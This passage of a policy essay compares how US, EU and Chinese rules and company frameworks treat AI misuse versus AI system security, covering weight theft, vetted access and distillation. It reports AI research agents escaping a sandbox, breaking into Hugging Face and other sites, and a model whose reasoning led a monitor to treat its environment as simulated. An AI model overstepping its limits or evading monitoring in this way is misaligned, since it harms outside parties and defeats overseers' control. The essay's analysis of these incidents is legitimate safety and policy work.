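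Graded protection would require Hugging Face to show that it had protected its platform, and OpenAI to show that it had protected its research computers. Neither requirement covers the harm that OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. The Cybersecurity Law's ban on breaking into other people's networks might apply to OpenAI, but its wording suits deliberate intruders, and it is doubtful that a company breaks the ban when its agents act against its wishes. The EU Code, unlike graded protection, places most of the responsibility on the company that built the agents.

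### The White House accord

The voluntary framework in the American order of June 2026 centres on early access to models before their release. It was not designed for this kind of failure, in which a research model that OpenAI never intended to release led the attack.

President Trump took a different approach on 29 September, when he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control:

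- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber risks, and ensures that they do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator does its own check.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports and oversees the work.

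The first layer deals directly with what happened in July, since under it a company could not excuse a break-in by pointing out that no customer had misused the model. The second layer might have helped OpenAI even more, because the company had a monitoring system but did not run it on the tests that went wrong. A board committee that received regular reports might have connected the warnings of May, June and early July, but only if someone had passed them on to it.

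However, when Anthropic tried a new monitor on its own incidents, it found that the monitor would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Using an outside evaluator doesn't guarantee safety either, since in Anthropic's cases an outside evaluator had built the environment with the open connection.

The accord also leaves much for the companies to decide. Business Standard notes that it sets no single testing method and creates no common auditor. The companies had already made more concrete changes. Anthropic asked its testing partners to check the sandbox before each evaluation, confirm that the task is possible and monitor the model as it works. Prompts must tell the model not to use the internet, rather than just state that it has no access. At OpenAI, staff who receive a severe alert must pause the activity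 unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

The accord sets no penalty for signatories that ignore it and does not require companies to publish their audits, PYMNTS reports. Trump called the accord morally binding. Publication matters because victims often fail to notice a break-in. In early September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI agents had taken over a German-language wiki and other sites, and that OpenAI had chosen not to disclose the takeovers. Under the accord, the company's board might have learned of that incident, but the owners of other websites would still have depended on the company or the press to tell them.

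### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) reports the state's argument that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. This argument can apply even without a malicious user. It also makes the distinction between misuse and security less important, because a court can ask whether the company took enough care with its filters, monitoring and sandbox together.

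The evidence is mixed on whether the attack was foreseeable. In May, agents had reached the internet without permission, and in separate training runs that month some had used Hugging Face credentials that were exposed online. Days before the main attack, staff had dealt with a takeover of an internal service. But OpenAI had tested the sandbox, and the agents escaped through flaws that even the software's maker did not know about. Much may depend on what managers knew at the time rather than what investigators found afterwards.

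Schneier asks why prosecutors haven't charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compares the case to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped. The comparison is useful, but Robert Morris released his program on purpose, though it spread further than he expected, while OpenAI had tried to contain its agents. That difference matters more in a criminal case about unauthorised access than in a civil case about inadequate safeguards.

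### The European Central Bank's deadline for banks

Financial regulators focused on the possible victims of attacks. The European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October to show how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks. According to PYMNTS, bank regulators had begun to act on the cyber risk from advanced AI months before the White House accord.

This approach has a practical advantage, because a bank needs the same defences whether an agent belongs to a criminal, has been taken over by someone else or has escaped from a test. The demand resembles the advice on withstanding AI-enabled attacks in NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, but it comes from the banks' own supervisor. However, the demand does not make the agents less capable or less likely to escape.

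Hugging Face's experience suggests that banks should have an open-weight AI model ready to run on their own computers before an attack. When the company's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because the evidence was full of real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers, which also kept stolen credentials from leaving its systems. It advised other defenders to prepare in the same way. Developers of commercial models could make such blocking less of a problem by giving vetted security teams access in advance.

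### The dispute over cryptography

By the end of the year, officials and developers also had to decide how to handle dangerous knowledge that models had produced in legitimate research, including research on the cryptography that protects bank payments, private messages and software updates. In November Google DeepMind announced that its agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in an old form of RSA encryption, according to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026).

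OpenAI and Anthropic also found weaknesses and told the US government about them. In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Digg summarised the report in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026).

The companies replied on 5 December in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), which did not announce a pause. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

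Both measures are necessary because a thief could copy the researchers' notes without touching the model weights, and a customer could ask a capable model to rediscover the weakness without stealing anything. Locking up the notes guards only against theft, so the model also has to refuse such requests. The EU Code tells companies to encrypt their model weights, so a serious weakness in the encryption they use could also make the weights easier to steal.

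A flaw in a cryptographic method is harder to repair than an ordinary software flaw. The government's clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, can send a report to the people who maintain a program, but thousands of products may use the same cryptographic method, and replacing it can take years. That is a reason to keep the details secret at first, but the NSA also has its own interest in secrecy because it works against foreign networks.

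The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If she is right, a pause at OpenAI and Anthropic would delay work on replacements, and researchers elsewhere could still find the same weaknesses.

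## Does treating the two as one weaken safeguards against misuse?

To handle the weaknesses their models had found in cryptography, OpenAI and Anthropic needed one measure against thieves and another against their own customers. A developer that thinks of both problems as "AI security" might deal with the thieves and forget the customers. This is the main worry about *conflation*, in which one label, test or control stands for both a model's offensive capability and the security of the AI system. The worry amounts to four claims:

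- Companies can count measures that protect their own systems as safeguards against misuse.
- The work goes to staff who protect the company's network and may never ask what the model could do to other people's.
- Nobody sets a level of hacking skill at which a developer must restrict a model's release.
- Incident reports don't show whether attackers used an AI system or attacked it.

If treating the two dangers as one causes these problems, they should be more common under rules that combine the dangers than under rules that separate them. The three regimes allow a rough comparison. NIST's generative AI profile combines the dangers, the EU Code separates them, and TC260's first framework in China separated its categories but not all of its countermeasures.

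### Security measures in place of misuse safeguards

NIST's profile gives this claim some support. Its Information Security actions focus more on protecting AI systems than on preventing their misuse, and its combined red-teaming exercise lets a company test its own defences instead of testing for misuse. But the same list of actions advises companies to test for offensive capability, so a company that neglected misuse would be ignoring part of NIST's advice.

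The clearest mix-up is in China's Framework 1.0. It put the two dangers in separate categories, yet its technical measure against AI-enabled cyberattacks was to protect the running model from tampering.

A well-guarded data centre lowers the risk of theft, but the EU Code still requires a company to test what its model can do for attackers. A company that has not signed the Code could use Recital 115 of the AI Act, which links jailbreaks to cybersecurity, to present its jailbreak defences as security work. It would still have to reduce systemic risk under Article 55.

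### Who does the work

The official texts mostly leave companies to organise their own staff, so they do little to address this claim. China's graded protection requires an operator to put someone in charge of security, but does not require that person to examine how the model could harm others. In the US, NIST planned to draw on its misuse draft for guides on securing AI systems, which could bring the advice to network security staff.

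Security experience might help with some of the work of preventing misuse. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to work through an attack stage by stage and look for bottlenecks that a model could remove. Someone who has defended a network, or broken into one with permission, is well placed to do this, but may know much less about training a model to refuse requests or deciding which customers to ban.

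OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public summary of how it meets the EU Code and a California law, describes a mixed arrangement. A Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a model's remaining risks are acceptable. The group's members can propose changes to the rules, as can the head of safety systems and the chief information security officer. This is one large company's description of itself, and a small developer with a single security engineer may work very differently.

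### A capability level that restricts release

Safeguards against misuse do have a gap, but conflating the two issues explains little of it. President Trump's order of June 2026 treats offensive capability almost entirely separately and sets a threshold for it, yet a developer whose model crosses that threshold need only decide whether to offer the government early access. The US gap more likely exists because the administration didn't want to license AI models. In China, Framework 2.0 has risk levels but doesn't make hacking skill a separate factor in them.

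The EU Code requires companies to define tiers for cyber offence and to withhold a model if the risk is unacceptable. OpenAI's governance framework has three:

- Tier 1: the model gives no more help than public sources, or gives technical help with known methods of attack.
- Tier 2: it greatly increases what a small group can do, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.
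- Tier 3: it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal.

The tier 3 description closely matches the "Critical" level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's older set of safety rules. Under those rules, OpenAI doesn't release a model at the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model at the Critical level needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI first published the rules in December 2023, before NIST's profile or the EU Code existed, so it didn't need an official category to start setting levels for dangerous capabilities.

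Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. None of the later changes that Anthropic (2026) lists up to May added one. In April the company nevertheless kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability. A developer can therefore restrict a model without having published a threshold, but outsiders can't predict when it will do so again.

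### Incident reports

This is the best supported of the four claims. NIST's suggested incident report has no place to say whether attackers used the AI system or attacked it. China's Framework 1.0 advises service providers to report security incidents and vulnerabilities, but a provider could read this as covering only attacks on itself. Reports under the EU Code are clearer, because they must name the victim and explain what happened.

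Public lists of incidents can have the same problem. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards with machine-written entries. One entry, OECD's *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms of Systematic Theft of AI Models* (2026), gives as a reason for its inclusion that the case involved AI systems and their development and use. The same reason would apply if a criminal had used a model to rob a bank. Anyone counting entries would have to read this one to learn that the American models were the target.

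Separate procedures have a drawback too. OpenAI has one response plan for AI safety incidents and another for cybersecurity incidents. If an outsider hijacked an OpenAI agent and used it to attack a supplier, the case could fall under either plan, and each team might assume the other was handling it.

### Evidence about what developers do

All of this evidence comes from documents, so it shows what a company could do while following the rules, but not whether companies neglect misuse because of a shared label. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, argue that loose use of "safety" and "security" can dilute research and misdirect policy. They reason from definitions and examples, and do not measure developers' conduct.

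A proper test would compare, for example, how much time similar companies spent on misuse tests under different rules. This would be difficult because the largest developers follow several sets of rules at once. OpenAI's governance framework, for instance, draws on both NIST's risk management framework and the EU Code.

Lin and colleagues' distinction between AI safety and AI security also shows how hard misuse is to place. They define safety as avoiding unintended harm, and security as withstanding deliberate attacks on the AI system. They illustrate the difference with a message that changes in transit. If noise changed it, the receiver can detect the error with a checksum, a short number calculated from the text. But an attacker who changes the message can also calculate a new checksum, so detecting the change requires a secret key.

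The illustration makes a good case against using one tool for two jobs. But suppose a customer asks a chatbot for malware and gets it without any trick. This fits awkwardly under safety, because the customer intends harm, and under security, because nobody has attacked the chatbot. Lin and colleagues say that misuse often lies where the two overlap. A company that divided all its work between their two definitions could still leave out cases like this one, which are the most ordinary kind of misuse.

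### Two imagined developers

Suppose two companies, Vault and Filter, have models that are equally good at hacking. Vault has excellent network security, but its model helps anyone who asks. Filter's model reliably refuses attackers, but its weights are easy to steal. Both companies have signed the EU Code and offer their services in the US, the EU and mainland China.

| Document | Vault: guarded weights, no refusals | Filter: reliable refusals, exposed weights | Force |
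|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's generative AI profile | Catches the problem if Vault follows the advice on misuse as well as on security | Catches the problem | Voluntary |
| NIST's draft AI 800-1 | Catches it through tests of the safeguards | Catches it through the objective on theft | Voluntary draft |
| US order of June 2026 | May find the hacking skill, but requires no refusals | May find the hacking skill, but sets no security standard for the developer | Voluntary for developers |
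| EU Code of Practice | Catches it through Commitments 2 to 5 | Catches it through Commitment 6, unless Filter is exempt | Voluntary, but supports a binding law |
| China's graded protection | Misses it | Catches it | Binding |
| China's Framework 2.0 | Mostly misses it | Catches it | Advisory |

In China, Vault could pass its annual security test while its model helped criminals. Filter would struggle to pass, because the inspectors check who can reach its systems and data.

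In the EU, Vault would have to add safeguards before selling its model, since tests would show that the model helped attackers and that nothing prevented it from doing so. Filter would have to protect its weights unless a more capable model was already free to download. In the US, officials could identify both models as dangerous, but the companies could still release them unchanged.

Filter's problem comes to light in more places than Vault's, probably because officials have been writing rules for network security much longer than for AI misuse. Vault's problem goes undetected in China mainly because the binding rules there don't require anyone to assess misuse. A new label would not change that, because China would still need a rule requiring the assessment.

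But Filter's failure would be harder to undo, because Filter could do nothing about a copy of its weights that someone had already made. If Vault discovered that criminals were using its model, it could close their accounts and train the model to refuse such requests.

### The case for treating them together

The strongest reason to treat the two dangers as one is that anyone who steals a model's weights escapes every limit on its use, including filters and monitoring. RAND cites an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, against less than half a cent to produce about 750 words with such a model once it exists. A thief pays only the running cost. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) likewise notes that an attacker who copies or alters the weights may be able to remove the safeguards. Protecting a dangerous model's weights is therefore itself a safeguard against misuse, since its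 filters would last only until the first successful theft.

Jailbreaks also belong to both subjects, because a customer who tricks a model into writing an exploit has both found a flaw in the developer's defences and misused the model. Testers find such flaws much as they find flaws in software. They look for a way around the defence, the developer repairs the defence, and they try again. Google's suggested measures against misuse include rewards for reporting weaknesses, which software companies have long offered.

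A hijacked agent is both a target and an attacker, so a team that studies only one role may miss how the agent was hijacked or whom it attacked. The break-ins of July 2026 also support joint work, because OpenAI's agents attacked both an outside company and OpenAI itself.

Anthropic's policy shows how a joint rule can work. It recommends that the developer of a model able to help with chemical or biological weapons make a strong case that neither the use of its products nor the theft of its model weights will make attackers much more likely to cause a catastrophe. If the same rule applied to hacking, both imagined companies would fail it, because Vault couldn't make the case about its products and Filter couldn't make it about theft.

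These are good reasons to plan for both dangers together, but they don't show that one measure can deal with both. Anthropic's rule works because a developer has to make both parts of the argument.

### RAND's security levels

RAND's report on model weights gives developers a common five-level scale for protection against theft. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professionals making opportunistic attempts. Level 3 is meant to stop theft by criminal syndicates and by a company's own employees. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state-backed hackers, and level 5 should withstand even the most capable states' top-priority operations.

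Each level includes the protections of the levels below it. At level 2, a company keeps the weights only on servers. At level 3, staff can work with them only through software that makes copying difficult, and at level 4 the hardware limits how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. RAND based the levels partly on interviews with 32 experts, who agreed much more about what weak attackers could do than about what strong ones could do, so the top levels are less certain. A separate project, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, has begun to turn level 5 into detailed requirements for data centres.

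RAND makes clear that the scale leaves out the misuse of legitimate access and the poisoning of training data, so Vault could reach level 5 and go on helping criminals. One measure at level 3 is to monitor or block queries that look malicious. This might stop some customers who want malware, but RAND lists it as a protection for the weights, so a company could follow the advice by blocking only attempts to extract its model.

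RAND has since applied the same approach to research know-how. Its *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that an employee can pass on some techniques in a short conversation, and that a leak could make dangerous capabilities easier to build. Securing model weights does little to prevent such leaks.

### Company rules that link hacking skill to security

Google's framework has a cyber threshold, which a model reaches when it gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause severe additional harm. Reaching this threshold triggers two separate sets of safeguards. Before Google releases the model outside the company, it requires the risk of misuse to be acceptable after measures such as refusals, monitoring and user checks, and it requires adequate protection for the weights.

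Google recommends protecting the weights at what it calls level 2+, which is RAND's level 2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, this was an increase on the company's earlier standard for misuse risks. Google accepts that states might want such a model, but argues that stronger protection would slow innovation too much, given that society could respond to a theft with automated defence and other changes.

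That argument depends on how quickly defenders can act. A thief could use the stolen model against those slowest to install fixes, such as small hospitals.

Google may also accept weaker protection if it matches what other companies apply to similar models, or if Google judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Matching other companies is reasonable for one developer, since a thief could steal a similar model elsewhere. But if every developer did this, each could cite the others' weak security as a reason not to improve its own.

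OpenAI provides the best example of such a rule in use. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The company strengthened the encryption and other protections for model weights, restricted network access, and paused work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements.

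Eleven days later, many of these tasks were still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. It estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. These burdens are substantial, and they resulted partly from a test of the model's ability to attack others.

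The attack on Hugging Face weeks earlier had already led OpenAI to pause some research and tighten its security, so it is hard to tell how much the company would have done in response to the Astra results alone. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explained that the company relies most on sandboxes and monitoring during training, and more on the model's own good behaviour and product controls as more people get access. So even a company that plans for all these risks together uses different protections at different stages.

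### Vetted access

Giving a hacking model only to approved defenders is mainly a safeguard against misuse, but it depends heavily on security. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes promoting access, managing it, or denying it by default, depending on how capable the model is, how important the defender's work is, and how mature the defender's security is. The defender's security thus becomes a condition for using an offensive capability. This is sensible, since a careless defender might let criminals into its account, but it could exclude small hospitals and local utilities that badly need help.

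OpenAI has two levels of vetted access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches*. Daybreak Blue offers general models for defensive work, and Daybreak Red offers models trained for hacking. OpenAI checks customers' identities, monitors their use and requires them to secure their accounts.

OpenAI tested its models on requests for advanced attack techniques, such as getting past a login. Its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of the requests for ordinary users and 2% through Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%. Stealing a Blue account would therefore give a criminal almost no advantage on these tasks, but stealing a Red one would help a great deal.

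The risk grew in November, when OpenAI gave a small group of Red customers GPT-6 Cyber, which it rated Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model had helped write working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. Stealing one customer's password to a model like this could be both a small security breach and a serious case of misuse.

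### Distillation

A model's abilities can also spread without a break-in. In *distillation*, a developer sends many questions to someone else's model and trains its own model on the answers. The developer doesn't get the original weights and usually copies the abilities only in part, but it avoids much of the work of building them from scratch.

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and MiniMax, among others, and lists the American models each targeted. According to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, the agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique but object to companies extracting restricted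 capabilities from other people's models.

Distillation is difficult to classify. RAND includes it among the ways to attack model weights, although the attacker imitates the model's behaviour without obtaining the weights. Under NIST's draft AI 800-1, a customer who distilled a model through a genuine account would be engaged in unauthorised use, but the result would look more like theft. Vault's excellent network security would not prevent this, because its rivals could buy access and train their models on the exploits Vault wrote. Any refusals Vault added later would not affect the copies.

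It is uncertain how well distillation spreads hacking skill. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that distilled models might not keep their abilities over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports his view that the copies lack the originals' full capabilities, but also that their makers can deliberately remove the safeguards. A weaker model without safeguards could still be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one that refuses to help.

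Refusals would probably slow the spread of hacking ability to rivals' models rather than stop it. If a model declines nearly all requests for advanced exploits, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, a rival that trains on its answers has few exploits to train on. But the rival can still copy general programming skill, which is a large part of hacking.

Monitoring accounts could help against both distillers and criminals. RAND's level 3 includes a limit on how many queries a customer can make with one set of credentials. CyberScoop reports that the agencies allege the Chinese companies spread millions of requests over different accounts and platforms. That would defeat a limit on each account. To catch them, a developer has to notice that apparently unrelated customers are working together. It needs the same ability to catch a criminal group that splits an attack into harmless-looking requests.

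### Labels, tests and controls

A shared label does not have to weaken safeguards against misuse. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes two standards under one label, ASL-3, one for making the company's models harder to misuse and one for protecting their weights. Anthropic applied both to Claude Opus 4, so the shared label did not let it apply only the easier one. TC260's Framework 1.0, by contrast, used separate labels but a single kind of control, and left a gap.

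The damage seems to come mainly from shared tests and controls, because a good result on theft can hide a bad result on malware.

Labels themselves do some harm, since they can make NIST's advice on release thresholds hard to find and incident reports unclear. A second tag on the advice and one more question on the incident form would easily fix both problems.

Changing the tests would take more work, but a single measurement of hacking skill could still trigger all of them. The developer would then have to report separately how often attackers got past the model's safeguards and whether hired intruders reached the weights. Vault would fail on the safeguards and Filter on the weights, and neither could offset its failure with a good result on the other test.
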